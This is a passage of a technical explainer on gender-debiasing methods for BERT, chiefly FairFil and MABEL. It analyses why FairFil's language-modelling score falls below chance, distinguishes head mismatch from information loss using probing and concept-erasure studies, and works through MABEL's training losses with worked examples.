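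The caption mentions only that FairFil was not trained with the head, which does not by itself explain the failure. Sent-Debias did not involve the head either, yet Meade and colleagues measured an LM score of 84.20 for it, marginally above BERT's, and a pseudo-perplexity of 4.48, compared with BERT's 4.47. Sent-Debias subtracts a few directions and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged, so the head can still use nearly all of it. FairFil recomputes all 768 numbers, so the explanation depends on whether its training keeps them arranged as they were in BERT's output.

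Nothing does. The proof below appears in neither paper, but it follows directly from the formulas above.

Take any trained filter and shuffle its 768 outputs into a new order, the same order for every sentence. Write P for the shuffle, so that the new output is P d. This is still a valid FairFil filter, because ReLU treats each number separately:

P · ReLU( A z + a ) = ReLU( P A z + P a )

In other words, one gets the shuffled filter by shuffling the rows of A and the entries of a. Now change the scoring network to match. Its first layer forms weighted sums of the numbers in d and d′, so moving each weight to the new position of its number leaves every sum unchanged. Call the adjusted network g*. Then

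g*( P d, P d′ ) = g( d, d′ )

for every pair of sentences. Every score in the formula for I_NCE is the same as before, and so is the loss. The regulariser makes no difference, since q also begins with weighted sums of the numbers in d and one can adjust it in the same way.

FairFil's loss is therefore the same for all 768! possible orders of the outputs. Multiplying any output by a positive constant and dividing the corresponding weights in g and q by the same constant also leaves the loss unchanged. BERT's head cannot adjust to a different order or scale because its weights are fixed.

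This proves that training does not favour a readable order, but a filter that began in the right order might stay in it, so the starting weights matter. Software libraries normally draw a new layer's weights at random, all from the same range, which makes every order of the outputs equally likely at the start. Since the loss is the same for every order, every order is also equally likely at the end. Even if each output corresponded exactly to one of BERT's 768 numbers, on average only one would be in its proper place.

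### An example with three numbers

A much smaller model makes the effect visible. Suppose that hidden states have only three numbers and that the head scores a word by the dot product of the hidden state with the word's embedding, leaving out the real head's other steps. The first number represents gender, with positive values for female. The second is large when the blank needs a word that describes a person, and the third when it needs a fruit. The vocabulary has three words:

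- gentle: (1, 1, 0)
- tough: (−1, 1, 0)
- banana: (0, 0, 1)

For the sentence "My sister is very ___", the encoder produces (1, 3, 0). "Gentle" scores 1 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 4, "tough" scores −1 + 3 = 2, and "banana" scores 0. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. The model correctly gives "banana" a low probability, but its gender bias makes "gentle" much more likely than "tough".

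| Vector given to the head | gentle | tough | banana |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3, 0), the original | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| (0, 3, 0), gender set to zero | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 3), last two numbers swapped | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Setting the gender number to zero makes "gentle" and "tough" equally likely, at 49% each, and leaves "banana" at 2%, as a debiasing method should. Swapping the last two numbers then raises "banana" to 91% and lowers "gentle" and "tough" to less than 5% each.

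The swap lost no information, since a new head with the same two numbers swapped in each embedding would score the words 3, 3 and 0 again. The swap would not change FairFil's loss either. Suppose the scoring network takes the dot product of two filtered sentence vectors, and another sentence has the vector (0, 2, 1). The score is 3 × 2 = 6 both before and after the swap, because both vectors change in the same way.

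The stereotype score does not register it either, since "gentle" and "tough" are still tied. Only the comparison with "banana" reveals the damage.

### Other possible causes

Reordering alone can explain the low LM score, but other features of FairFil could also damage word prediction, and some of them would destroy information rather than rearrange it.

One is the ReLU function. BERT's head uses the negative numbers in the hidden states. In the example above, "My brother is very ___" might give (−1, 3, 0), for which "tough" scores 4 and "gentle" scores 2. Applying ReLU with no other change would turn the vector into (0, 3, 0) and remove the stereotype about the brother. The vector for the sister has no negative numbers, so it would keep its stereotype.

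ReLU does not have to lose information, however. If all the numbers in z lie between −1 and 1, as they do after a tanh, a filter can first add 1 to each of them, which leaves no negative numbers for ReLU to discard. Ordinary hidden states have no such limits, so a shift that works for sentence vectors might leave some of their numbers negative. With random starting weights and constants near zero, roughly half the outputs for a typical input would be zero. The remaining 384 or so could not in general determine all 768 original numbers, although they might still determine the most important features.

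A second difficulty is that the filter learned from sentence vectors, but the test applies it to single tokens. If He and colleagues trained it on the processed [CLS] vector, it never received an ordinary hidden state during training. The extra layer that processes [CLS] mixes the vector's numbers, so the 37th number of a sentence vector has no particular connection with the 37th number of a hidden state. Even a filter that reproduced sentence vectors perfectly might therefore handle tokens badly.

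The matching exercise is also easier than predicting words. Picking one partner out of 128 takes at most 7 bits of information, or seven yes-or-no questions, and a rough idea of the topic may often be enough. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 30,000 can take nearly 15 bits. A filter could therefore achieve a very low FairFil loss and still discard details that distinguish "determined" from "soft". Once the topic has identified the partner, the loss neither rewards nor penalizes discarding them.

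A debiasing method can learn from sentence vectors and still leave BERT's head working. Meade and colleagues found this with Sent-Debias, which removes directions estimated from sentences. In their version, the sentence vector was an average of ordinary hidden states, so its numbers had the same arrangement as those the head receives.

Cheng and colleagues do not state the filter's starting weights, which may be the most important detail. If the filter had started by copying its input, apart from the ReLU, some of BERT's arrangement might have survived, and the original FairFil might have scored well above 45. A random start would scramble the numbers before training began, and training would not tend to unscramble them.

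One of Cheng and colleagues' experiments allows a rough estimate of how far training moves the filter's weights. They trained filters on parts of a 13,750-sentence Wikipedia set, and with only a fifth of it, FairFil still reduced SEAT bias more than Sent-Debias. Training on that fifth took about 220 steps if they kept their usual batch size and ten passes. At their learning rate of 0.00001, a standard optimiser such as Adam would have moved each weight by roughly 0.002 at most, while a common random initialisation for a layer of this size gives weights of up to 0.036. A filter that started with random weights would therefore have changed little. Part of its good SEAT score might have come from the random mixing of the numbers rather than from training. Running SEAT on an untrained filter would test this.

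Most likely, the filter's random initialization scrambled the vectors and the loss did nothing to restore their order. ReLU and the training on sentence vectors may also have removed information. The LM score cannot separate these effects because it would be low in either case. Determining whether the information is gone or just unreadable by BERT's original head requires training a new head or classifier on the filtered vectors.

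### A score below chance

If BERT's head cannot read FairFil's output, it should do about as well as guessing, which would give an LM score of 50 on StereoSet, as Nadeem and colleagues define the score. FairFil scored 44.85, meaning that it preferred the meaningless word to the meaningful one in more than half of the comparisons.

Chance is unlikely to explain the low score. In the MABEL code repository, He, Xia and colleagues report LM scores for the gender items alone, which would be 771 items. If a model scored the options at random, its LM score would then have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so a single run at 45 would be more than three standard deviations below the mean. An average of 45 over three runs would be even less likely, although the runs share the same items and are not fully independent.

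This is conjecture, but the broken head's output may hardly depend on the sentence. If so, the head would rank the vocabulary in nearly the same order every time, and the LM score would depend on where the test's words fell in that ranking. Some of StereoSet's meaningless options are common, concrete nouns such as "fish", "banana" and "computer". Many of the meaningful options are adjectives such as "determined". A fixed ranking that put such nouns slightly ahead of such adjectives would give a score below 50, the level expected from chance, in every run.

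FairFil's design could plausibly lead the head to rank words in nearly the same order for every blank. A ReLU layer outputs only zeros and positive numbers, so its output vectors tend to point in similar directions. For a large random layer without constants, two inputs at right angles produce outputs with an average cosine of about 0.32, and inputs that are already similar become even more so. The head would then receive much the same vector for every blank, and the constants it adds to each word's score would have more influence on the ranking.

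The small spread between the runs partly fits this account. If each random filter had produced its own arbitrary ranking, some runs should have scored above 50 and others below. Three scores under 47 suggest a cause common to the filters, such as the constants in BERT's head.

Word frequency alone probably does not explain the ranking. Pikuliak and colleagues found that stereotypical words are often more common in English than their opposites. A head that ranked words mainly by frequency should therefore have a stereotype score clearly above 50, and one that ranked rare words higher should score below 50. FairFil's score of 50.93 is too close to 50 to strongly suggest either pattern.

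One could easily test this conjecture by giving the filtered model each item's three options in a sentence taken from a different item. If the LM score stayed near 45, the head would be ranking the words without regard to the sentence.

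## Is the information unreadable or gone?

An encoder that fails at predicting masked words after debiasing may have a head mismatch, information loss, or some of each. In a head mismatch, the vectors still contain the information needed to predict words, but the existing prediction head cannot use it. In information loss, the vectors no longer contain that information, so no new head could recover it. A mismatch is easy to repair by training a new head and leaving the encoder unchanged, but information loss requires changing the debiasing itself.

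### Measuring the two faults

Let h be BERT's hidden state at a masked position and v the vector that takes its place after debiasing. Write L_old(v) for the average loss of BERT's own head on v, and L_best(v) for the lowest average loss that any newly trained head can reach on v. The damage then splits into two parts:

L_old(v) − L_best(h) = [ L_old(v) − L_best(v) ] + [ L_best(v) − L_best(h) ]

The first bracket measures head mismatch and the second measures information loss.

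Training a new head on the frozen vectors gives an estimate of L_best(v). If the fault is pure mismatch, the new head should predict words about as well as BERT does. If the information is entirely gone, the new head should do no better than a head that ignores its input. But even a head that ignores its input can learn how common each word is, so it would beat a broken head that favours arbitrary words. To show that the vectors kept some information, the new head therefore has to beat predictions based on word frequency alone, as well as the old head.

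"Any head" also needs a limit, because an encrypted vector contains all the original information, but nobody could train a head to use it. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from vectors, avoids this problem by using predictive V-information, which counts only the information that classifiers in a chosen family V can extract. For word prediction, the natural choice for V is heads built like BERT's own.

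In one case, a new head of this kind is certain to recover everything. Suppose that debiasing applied only a reversible linear change, v = M h + m. BERT's head starts by computing W h + b. A new head can use the weights W M⁻¹ and the constants b − W M⁻¹ m instead, and then

W M⁻¹ v + b − W M⁻¹ m = W h + b

Adjusting the dense layer alone can undo some changes to h, such as shuffling or rescaling its numbers. The rest of the head then receives the same numbers as before, so every prediction is the same. The dense layer can't undo FairFil's ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero.

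A filter computes v from h alone, so it can lose information but cannot add any. A retrained encoder works from the text itself, so its vectors may contain more information about the hidden word than BERT's did.

### A head that fails without a filter

MABEL further trains all of BERT, using a masked language modelling loss and losses that compare sentence vectors. He et al. also trained a version without the masked language modelling loss and tested it with BERT's original head.

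| Model | LM score | Stereotype score | ICAT | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MABEL | 84.6 | 56.2 | 74.0 | 50.8 |
| MABEL without the MLM loss | 55.8 | 51.1 | 54.6 | 44.3 |

The LM score falls most of the way to 50, the level of guessing. The CrowS-Pairs score of 44.3 corresponds to 116 of 262 pairs, at the edge of what guessing would produce. He et al. attribute the drop to the head being "no longer compatible" with the trained encoder, and interpret the stereotype score of 51.1 as a sign of randomness rather than fairness.

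This version of MABEL has no filter, no ReLU after the last layer and no randomly initialised layer between encoder and head, so its hidden states started out in exactly the arrangement the head needs. About 2,100 training steps at MABEL's standard settings (two passes over 134,000 sentence pairs in batches of 128) were enough to make the head nearly useless. A head can therefore fail without a random start, although a random start may well explain FairFil's failure.

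The likely reason is that no training loss constrained the hidden states at masked positions. Without the MLM loss, the training sentences contain no [MASK] tokens, and the remaining losses depend only on sentence vectors. The encoder uses the same weights at every position, so changes that improve the sentence vectors also alter the hidden states at masks.

He et al. attribute the loss to incompatibility, which is plausible, but they did not train a new head to check whether the hidden states had kept their content.

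### Results with frozen encoders

He and colleagues did train new classifiers on frozen encoders. They used SentEval, a collection of small classification tasks that includes judging film and product reviews, sorting questions by type and recognising paraphrases. For each task, they fitted a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to the hidden state of [CLS]. They also trained a linear probe on Bias-in-Bios, a set of about 206,500 short biographies, to pick each person's occupation from 28 options.

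| Encoder | SentEval average | SentEval without the paraphrase task | Bias-in-Bios linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 83.73 | 86.8 | 79.63 |
| MABEL | 83.81 | 86.3 | 80.98 |
| MABEL without the MLM loss | 84.56 | 86.7 | 80.68 |
| FairFil | 80.57 | 82.5 | 74.69 |
| Sent-Debias | 74.33 | 75.0 | 75.55 |

MABEL without the MLM loss has the highest SentEval average, even though BERT's head predicts masked words poorly from its output. Its lead over BERT comes entirely from the paraphrase task, which MABEL's training on related sentence pairs helps with. On the other six tasks, it matches BERT. This suggests that its sentence vectors have lost little information, which fits He and colleagues' explanation.

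FairFil's filter discarded some of the information in BERT's vectors or put it in a form that a linear classifier cannot use. FairFil is less accurate than BERT on six of the seven SentEval tasks, and the accuracy of a linear probe on biographies drops by about five points. Sampling error on the test set of some 20,000 biographies is only about 0.3 points. Reordering cannot explain the drop, because it does not affect a newly trained classifier. A more flexible classifier might recover part of the information, so the drop may overstate the loss.

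Fine-tuning hides most of this. FairFil averages 80.9 on GLUE and BERT 81.8, but during fine-tuning the BERT encoder inside FairFil can adapt to the fixed filter and pass on a blocked feature in another form. Fine-tuning also shrinks the gap between FairFil and BERT on the biographies from five points to one. FairFil scores higher than BERT on three of the eight GLUE tasks, and almost two thirds of its overall deficit comes from MRPC, a paraphrase task on which its frozen vectors beat BERT's by almost four points. The GLUE average is therefore weak evidence of what the filter's output contained before fine-tuning.

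A more basic objection to all the frozen results is that they come from the vector for [CLS], while word prediction uses the vector at [MASK]. An encoder could keep the topic and tone of a sentence in the [CLS] vector but lose the identity of the missing word from the [MASK] vector. The tasks are also coarse, since choosing among 28 occupations takes fewer than five bits of information, while guessing a missing word well can take many more.

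Sent-Debias has the lowest SentEval average in the table, yet its LM score in Meade and colleagues' tests was as good as BERT's. The two teams built their versions of Sent-Debias differently, so the comparison is rough. Still, poor sentence vectors evidently don't prove that a model predicts words poorly, and good sentence vectors may not prove that it predicts them well.

He et al. also tested the encoders on coreference, working out which expressions refer to the same person or thing. This task relies on the vectors of individual words. FairFil scored 71.8 and BERT scored 73.5. But they again fine-tuned the encoders for this test, and they didn't mask any words.

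### What new heads recover

Experiments on other models show that both faults occur. The clearest case of mismatch comes from reading a model's earlier layers. In *Jump to Conclusions*, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) passed hidden states at masked positions from each layer of the 24-layer BERT directly to its prediction head, which is fitted only to the last layer. For the first ten layers, the head's top word was almost never among the full model's ten most likely words.

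They then used 9,000 Wikipedia sentences to fit one matrix per layer, which converts that layer's hidden states into approximate last-layer ones. When they applied the same head to the converted states from those ten layers, its top word matched the complete model's predictions in 8% to 52% of cases. The rate depended on the layer and on whether the word had to be the model's first choice or only one of its top ten. The matrix converts each vector without using the rest of the sentence, so the information must already have been in the vector.

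In one example, the input was "aldridge had shoulder surgery in [MASK]". Halfway through the network, the head's top predictions were "cyclist", "emergencies" and "seniors". With the matrix, they became "2009", "2008" and "2010". The full model's top predictions were months, but a year is also a sensible answer.

For a different sentence, the head again suggested "seniors" at the same layer, and at the fourth layer it suggested "fellowship" for both sentences. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes a similar effect in GPT-Neo, a text generator, where direct readings of the hidden states favoured certain words until the end of the network. This makes it more plausible that a mismatched head ranks words in much the same order whatever the sentence, which could explain why FairFil's LM score is below 50.

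The tuned lens is another way to repair a mismatch. It keeps the model's output layer and trains a small linear converter, called a translator, to go before it. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) explains that training brings the translated predictions as close as possible to the model's final ones. The same method could test FairFil, but a translator trained to match BERT's predictions would learn to reproduce BERT's stereotypes wherever the vectors made that possible.

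Earlier layers differ from a debiased encoder because no one has trained them for a new purpose. In *BERTnesia*, Wallat and Singh (2020) came closer to the experiment needed for FairFil. They fine-tuned BERT for several tasks, froze the resulting models and trained a new prediction head for every layer. Each head had the same design as BERT's and about 24 million weights, most of them in the output vectors for the 30,000 words in the vocabulary. They trained the heads on WikiText-2 with 15% of the tokens masked, starting from BERT's original weights. Random starting weights worked equally well in the early and middle layers but worse in the last few.

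An extended version of the study by Wallat, Singh and Anand (2021) reports the masked-word loss at the last layer. The third column shows this loss as a number of equally likely words, as pseudo-perplexity does.

| BERT after fine-tuning for | Loss | Equivalent choice |
|---|---|---|
| nothing further (original head) | 2.12 | 8 words |
| ranking search results | 2.06 | 8 words |
| answering questions, including unanswerable ones | 2.78 | 16 words |
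| answering questions | 2.93 | 19 words |
| marking names | 3.76 | 43 words |

The ranking model kept nearly all the information needed for word prediction. Its slight lead over BERT probably means little, because its head had just been trained on WikiText-2, the source of the test, and BERT's had not. The model that marks names lost a great deal of that information. Marking names only requires telling people, places and organisations from everything else, so its training did not reward preserving the difference between, say, two adjectives.

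Wallat and colleagues do not report how BERT's old head performed on the fine-tuned encoders, so their figures measure information loss but not mismatch.

MABEL's training is more like ranking than like marking names, because recognising that one sentence follows from another depends on the details of both texts, as does deciding whether a passage answers a query. If MABEL were trained without the MLM loss, a new head would therefore probably recover most of BERT's ability to predict masked words, though this is a guess from one similar case.

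Contrastive training does not always cause a mismatch. In *What Are You Token About?* (2022), Ram, Bezalel and colleagues examined DPR, a search model made by training BERT contrastively on questions and passages. They passed its question vectors through BERT's unchanged prediction head. For "where do the great lakes meet the ocean", the top words included "lakes", "shore", "ocean" and "river". When a question and its matching passage shared a word, that word was among the head's top 20 for the question 63% of the time, compared with 16% before the contrastive training.

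DPR's task, matching questions to passages that answer them, may explain this. Such passages usually repeat some of the question's words, so vectors that identify words help with the matching. The test was also easier than masked-word prediction, because it used vectors for whole texts and the predicted words only had to be related to the text, not fit a gap. Still, it shows that training with a contrastive loss can produce vectors that BERT's head can turn into words, even though the head was not used in that training.

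One could also measure the fit between encoder and head directly. In *Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared each word's embedding with the average hidden state at positions where that word was the right answer, and reported how much the cosine between the two varied from word to word. Over the whole vocabulary, this spread was 0.056 for BERT and 0.064 for MABEL, so the published MABEL, which was trained with the MLM loss, had changed little by this measure. The spread is a poor measure of fit by itself, because it would be zero if every embedding were equally unrelated to its hidden states. The average cosine would be more informative, especially for FairFil and MABEL without the MLM loss.

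### Removing information on purpose

Amnesic probing approaches information loss from the other side: researchers remove a known property from BERT's vectors and see how much worse it predicts words. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which others use to remove gender. INLP repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property, such as the part of speech, from the vectors.
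2. Project the vectors so that every direction the classifier used is set to zero.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and stop when it does no better than always naming the most common class.

A projection leaves the other directions unchanged, so BERT's output layer can still use them. A drop in accuracy should therefore reflect lost information rather than a mismatch between the vectors and the output layer. But any large change to the vectors might lower accuracy, whatever it removes, and INLP may also remove information that is only correlated with the property. To control for the first problem, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions. To control for the second, they added the true value of the property to each vector as 32 extra numbers and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovered, the missing property could account for the drop.

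The table shows the percentage of masked words for which BERT's top choice was correct. A dependency label is a word's grammatical role, such as subject or object.

| Vectors | Part of speech, 12 classes | Part of speech, 45 classes | Dependency labels, 41 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 56.98 | 56.98 | 56.98 |
| After INLP | 33.28 | 6.01 | 4.67 |
| After removing as many random directions | 54.55 | 24.69 | 4.67 |
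| After INLP, with the true label given back | 66.49 | 59.51 | 20.46 |

The result in the first column is the most convincing. Removing 240 directions with INLP lowered accuracy by 24 points, while removing 240 random directions lowered it by less than three. BERT evidently uses part of speech to predict words.

The dependency column is an example of complete information loss. INLP removed 820 directions from vectors with only 768 dimensions, so nothing was left. The output layer received the same input every time and was right in 4.67% of cases, presumably by always choosing one very common token. Retraining it with only the true labels raised accuracy to 20%.

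Restoring the part-of-speech label gives the output layer information that BERT normally has to infer for a hidden word, which is why accuracy rose above the original 57%. This extra information could hide other damage. A fairer comparison would add the same labels to unchanged vectors.

Part of speech matters for StereoSet too. In "Girls tend to be more [MASK] than boys", the meaningless option "fish" is a noun where an adjective belongs. A filter that lost part-of-speech information could fail such items even if it kept the topic of the sentence.

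The random control also suggests that FairFil's ReLU does not by itself make word prediction impossible. BERT's vectors are so redundant that removing nearly a third of their directions at random hardly affects word prediction. If the ReLU sets half of FairFil's outputs to zero, a new head might still predict words fairly well from the rest.

INLP removes far more directions than a property needs. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with two methods that remove fewer directions. Mean projection removes only one direction per class, the direction of the difference between that class's average vector and the average of all the others.

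LEACE, short for "least-squares concept erasure", rests on a theorem. *LEACE* proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when all classes have the same average vector. The method makes these averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible:

r(x) = x − S⁻¹ Q S (x − m)

Here m is the average of all the vectors. S rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction, Q picks out the part that is correlated with the labels, and S⁻¹ undoes the rescaling. The formula subtracts only the resulting piece from x. The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, so a nonlinear one might still find the property.

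The next table again gives the accuracy on masked words, with the result for random directions in brackets.

| Method | Part of speech, 12 classes | Part of speech, 45 classes | Dependency labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 33.29 (54.29) | 13.94 (4.67) | 16.96 (9.24) |
| Mean projection | 48.56 (56.87) | 34.20 (56.69) | 44.61 (56.70) |
| LEACE | 50.44 (56.74) | 37.60 (56.58) | 48.20 (56.54) |

With INLP, random removal did more harm than targeted removal in two of the three cases. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that those two results cannot show whether BERT uses the property. With mean projection and LEACE, targeted removal had a clear effect and random removal had almost none.

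INLP may have failed partly because of how the control counts directions. For the 45 parts of speech, INLP removed 900 directions, but many of them overlapped, and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured a drop of only 440 in the number of independent dimensions in the data. Random directions hardly ever overlap, so removing 900 of them removes everything. In Elazar and colleagues' experiment, BERT was still 24.69% accurate after losing 675 random directions, well above the 13.94% here. INLP would probably have passed a control that removed 440 random directions.

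The more precise methods still give a better estimate of how much accuracy BERT loses when a property is removed. Removing the 12 parts of speech lowers accuracy by 6.5 points with LEACE and by 24 with INLP. Much of the drop with INLP may therefore come from removing other information, although LEACE could understate the loss if BERT's vectors also encode part of speech in ways that a linear classifier misses.

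### The missing experiment

Amnesic probing works with the original output layer because a projection leaves most of the vector unchanged. FairFil recomputes every number in the vector, so it needs a new output layer, which neither Cheng and colleagues nor He and colleagues trained.

The experiment would freeze BERT and the filter, mask words in ordinary text, and train a head on the filter's output at the masked positions. Wallat and Singh's training procedure is a good starting point, but a larger text than WikiText-2 would be better, because its two million or so words are few for a head with 24 million weights. Random starting weights are also worth trying, since BERT's original weights might be a bad start for scrambled vectors. The same training would have to run on several other inputs for comparison.

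| Input to the new head | Purpose |
|---|---|
| BERT's own hidden states | the best result one can expect |
| BERT's hidden states, shuffled | should match the first, or the training is at fault |
| the same vector every time | what word frequency alone achieves |
| output of an untrained filter | the cost of a random layer with ReLU |
| output of the trained FairFil filter | the cost of FairFil as a whole |
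| MABEL without the MLM loss | mismatch without a filter |

The share of BERT's word-prediction ability that FairFil destroyed would be

( loss with FairFil − loss with BERT ) / ( loss with a constant input − loss with BERT )

A value near 0 would mean that the old head failed only because of mismatch, and a value near 1 would mean that the information is gone. Training only the dense layer first, and then the whole head, would show how much of the mismatch is a simple linear rearrangement. Several filters with different random starts would be necessary, since one might lose more information than another by chance.

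For FairFil, the evidence so far suggests a value well below 1 but above 0. Its frozen sentence vectors lost several points of accuracy but not all of it, and many directions can be removed from BERT's vectors without much harm. For MABEL without the MLM loss, the value is probably close to 0.

If a new head restored word prediction, its stereotype score would show whether the filter had removed the stereotypes. FairFil's score of 50.93 can't show this, because it came from a head that was close to guessing. If the new head also scored about 51, the filter had removed the stereotypes. If it scored about 60, as BERT does, the filter had only made them, like everything else, unreadable to the old head.

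## Joint training with masked language modelling

MABEL (Method for Attenuating Gender Bias using Entailment Labels), by He and colleagues, trains an encoder on masked-word prediction and two debiasing losses at the same time. It starts from ordinary BERT and adjusts all of its weights. It adds no filter, so the hidden states still go straight to the prediction head.

### The training pairs

MABEL's text comes from datasets for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). If the hypothesis follows, the two sentences form an entailment pair. For example, "A woman repairs a bicycle in the street" entails "A woman is outdoors".

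He et al. kept only the entailment pairs with a gendered word in at least one sentence. They kept 112,700 of the 190,100 entailment pairs in SNLI, whose sentences describe photographs, and 21,500 of the 130,900 in MNLI, which draws on many kinds of writing. Photo captions therefore make up 84% of the 134,200 pairs they kept.

A program then makes a gender-swapped copy of each pair, using the same ten word pairs as FairFil. The list matches "her" with "his" and leaves out "him", so "A man helps her" would become "A woman helps his". The encoder also learns to predict words from sentences like this one.

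### The three losses

Each training example now has four sentences: a premise p, a hypothesis h and their swapped copies p̂ and ĥ. The first two losses compare sentence vectors. MABEL takes these from [CLS] and, during training, passes them through a small extra network. Write sim(p, h) for the cosine between two of these vectors. The contrastive loss for pair i is

L_CL(i) = − ln [ exp( sim(pᵢ, hᵢ)/τ ) / Σⱼ ( exp( sim(pᵢ, hⱼ)/τ ) + exp( sim(pᵢ, ĥⱼ)/τ ) ) ]
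 − ln [ exp( sim(p̂ᵢ, ĥᵢ)/τ ) / Σⱼ ( exp( sim(p̂ᵢ, hⱼ)/τ ) + exp( sim(p̂ᵢ, ĥⱼ)/τ ) ) ]

The first line is small when the encoder can pick out h as the partner of p from all the hypotheses in the batch and their swapped copies. The second line does the same for the swapped premise. The temperature τ controls how much a small difference in cosine affects the loss. He and colleagues adapted their code from SimCSE, a method for training sentence vectors, which sets τ to 0.05 by default. If a hypothesis has no gendered word, they leave its swapped copy out of the sum because the two are identical.

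He and colleagues expected this loss to reduce bias by bringing similar concepts of opposite gender closer together. The formula partly works against that, because it treats ĥ, which differs from h only in gender, as a wrong answer for p. An encoder that ignored gender would give both hypotheses the same vector, so the right one could never have a probability above one half, and each line of the loss would be at least ln 2, or 0.69. The contrastive loss therefore rewards an encoder for tracking whether a sentence is about a man or a woman. Tracking gender is not stereotyping in itself, since a reader also needs to know that "she" refers to a woman.

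The alignment loss deals with unequal treatment. For a batch of m pairs,

L_AL = (1/m) Σᵢ ( sim(p̂ᵢ, ĥᵢ) − sim(pᵢ, hᵢ) )²

The debiasing loss is zero when swapping the gender leaves the similarity between premise and hypothesis unchanged. It probably acts most directly on stereotypes when only the premise has a gendered word. For example, if the premise is "A woman in overalls repairs a car" and the hypothesis is "A mechanic is working", swapping changes the woman to a man but doesn't change the hypothesis, so the loss penalises an encoder that places the mechanic closer to the man than to the woman.

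The third loss is ordinary masked language modelling on 15% of the tokens in all the sentences, including the swapped ones. Each sentence goes through the encoder twice, once intact for the first two losses and once with masks for the third. The total is

L = (1 − α) L_CL + α L_AL + λ L_MLM, with α = 0.05 and λ = 0.1

Like MABEL, Gender-tuning (Ghanbarzadeh, Huang and colleagues, 2023) adds masked language modelling to the training, but it does this while fine-tuning the model for a particular task.

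### One pair through all three losses

Take the woman with the bicycle and suppose, with invented numbers, that the encoder gives these cosines:

| | "A woman is outdoors" | "A man is outdoors" |
|---|---|---|
| "A woman repairs a bicycle in the street" | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| "A man repairs a bicycle in the street" | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The other hypotheses in the batch describe unrelated scenes, with cosines around 0.2, and hardly affect the result. With τ at 0.05, the right hypothesis has a probability of 88% for the woman's premise and 95% for the man's. The contrastive loss is −ln 0.88 − ln 0.95, or about 0.18.

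The matching cosines are 0.80 for the woman and 0.90 for the man, so the alignment loss is 0.10 squared, or 0.01. To reduce it, training has to bring the two cosines closer together.

Suppose the program masks "bicycle" in the first premise and the head gives that word a probability of 0.2. The third loss is then −ln 0.2, or 1.61. The program may also mask "bicycle" in the swapped premise, where the head has to predict the word for a man in an otherwise identical context.

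After weighting, the contrastive loss contributes 0.167 to the total, the MLM loss 0.161 and the alignment loss 0.0005. The alignment loss also has little influence on the direction of training here. Raising the woman's cosine from 0.80 to 0.81 would lower the weighted contrastive loss by about 0.02 and the weighted alignment loss by about 0.0001. The alignment loss gains relative influence once the encoder picks nearly every hypothesis with confidence, because the contrastive loss can then fall only slightly further.

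### Why the head keeps working

The MLM loss connects the encoder to the head through its gradient, which gives the change in the loss for a small change in each number. Recall that the head turns the hidden state into a vector z and gives each word w the score s(w) = e(w) · z + c(w). If the correct token is t, the gradients are

∂L/∂z = Σ p(w) e(w) − e(t), summed over the vocabulary
∂L/∂s(w) = p(w) − 1 for w = t, and p(w) for every other word

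Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes z towards the embedding of the correct word and away from the average embedding of the words the head had predicted. Backpropagation carries this correction through the head's dense layer into the encoder, which adjusts to produce hidden states the head can use. The head's weights also change to fit the hidden states better.

The gradient from the masked-word loss grows as the model's predictions get worse. If the head gives the correct word a probability of 0.95, the gradient on that word's score has a size of 0.05. If the debiasing losses disturb the hidden states so much that the probability falls to 0.01, the size rises to 0.99, about twenty times as large.

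FairFil's loss stays the same if the 768 numbers in its output are reordered. MABEL's contrastive and alignment losses are similarly insensitive to order, because the small extra network could adapt to a new one. The MLM loss does depend on the order as long as the head keeps its present weights. Shuffling the encoder and head in the same way would leave word prediction just as good, but training moves in small steps, and the states in between would predict words badly. An encoder and head that match at the start are therefore likely to stay close to their original arrangement.

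The prediction head and the encoder fit each other at the start of training. SimCSE's code creates a head with random weights and then copies BERT's pretrained head over it. MABEL's code also creates a new head and then loads a second, complete BERT, apparently only to supply the head's weights. Nothing in SimCSE's code freezes the head, so training updates it along with the encoder, and MABEL very probably does the same.

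Standard BERT uses the same word embeddings e(w) at the input and in the prediction head, while SimCSE's head has its own copy, which can drift away from the original during training. MABEL converts a trained model to the standard BERT format before testing it. If the head then shares the input embeddings again, as it normally does in that format, the conversion discards the head's trained copy. MABEL's results suggest that any drift was harmless.

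A trainable head also makes it harder to tell what the MLM loss achieved. The loss may have kept the hidden states close to BERT's, or the head may have adapted to them as they changed. The version without the MLM loss, whose LM score was only 55.8, had to use BERT's original head, so comparing it with the full model does not distinguish these explanations. Testing MABEL's finished encoder with the original head, or freezing the head during joint training, could distinguish them.

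### Results on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs

MABEL's LM score averaged 84.80 over three runs, compared with 84.17 for BERT. He and colleagues describe this as a modest improvement, but the standard deviation between runs was 0.39, so the safer conclusion is that word prediction on this test did not get worse. The stereotype score fell from 60.28 to 56.92, about a third of the way to 50. ICAT rose from 66.86 to 73.07, the highest in their comparison, and the CrowS-Pairs score fell from 57.25 to 50.76.

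FairFil's stereotype score of 50.93 is much closer to 50 than MABEL's 56.92. He et al. still prefer MABEL because FairFil's low LM score suggests that its predictions were close to random. MABEL's head can still predict words, so its stereotype score at least measures the model's preferences.

The gain appears in more than one encoder. He and colleagues also released MABEL versions of three others, and the table gives each encoder's scores before and after training. The BERT-base figures differ slightly from the averages above because they come from a single model.

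| Encoder | LM score | Stereotype score | ICAT | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
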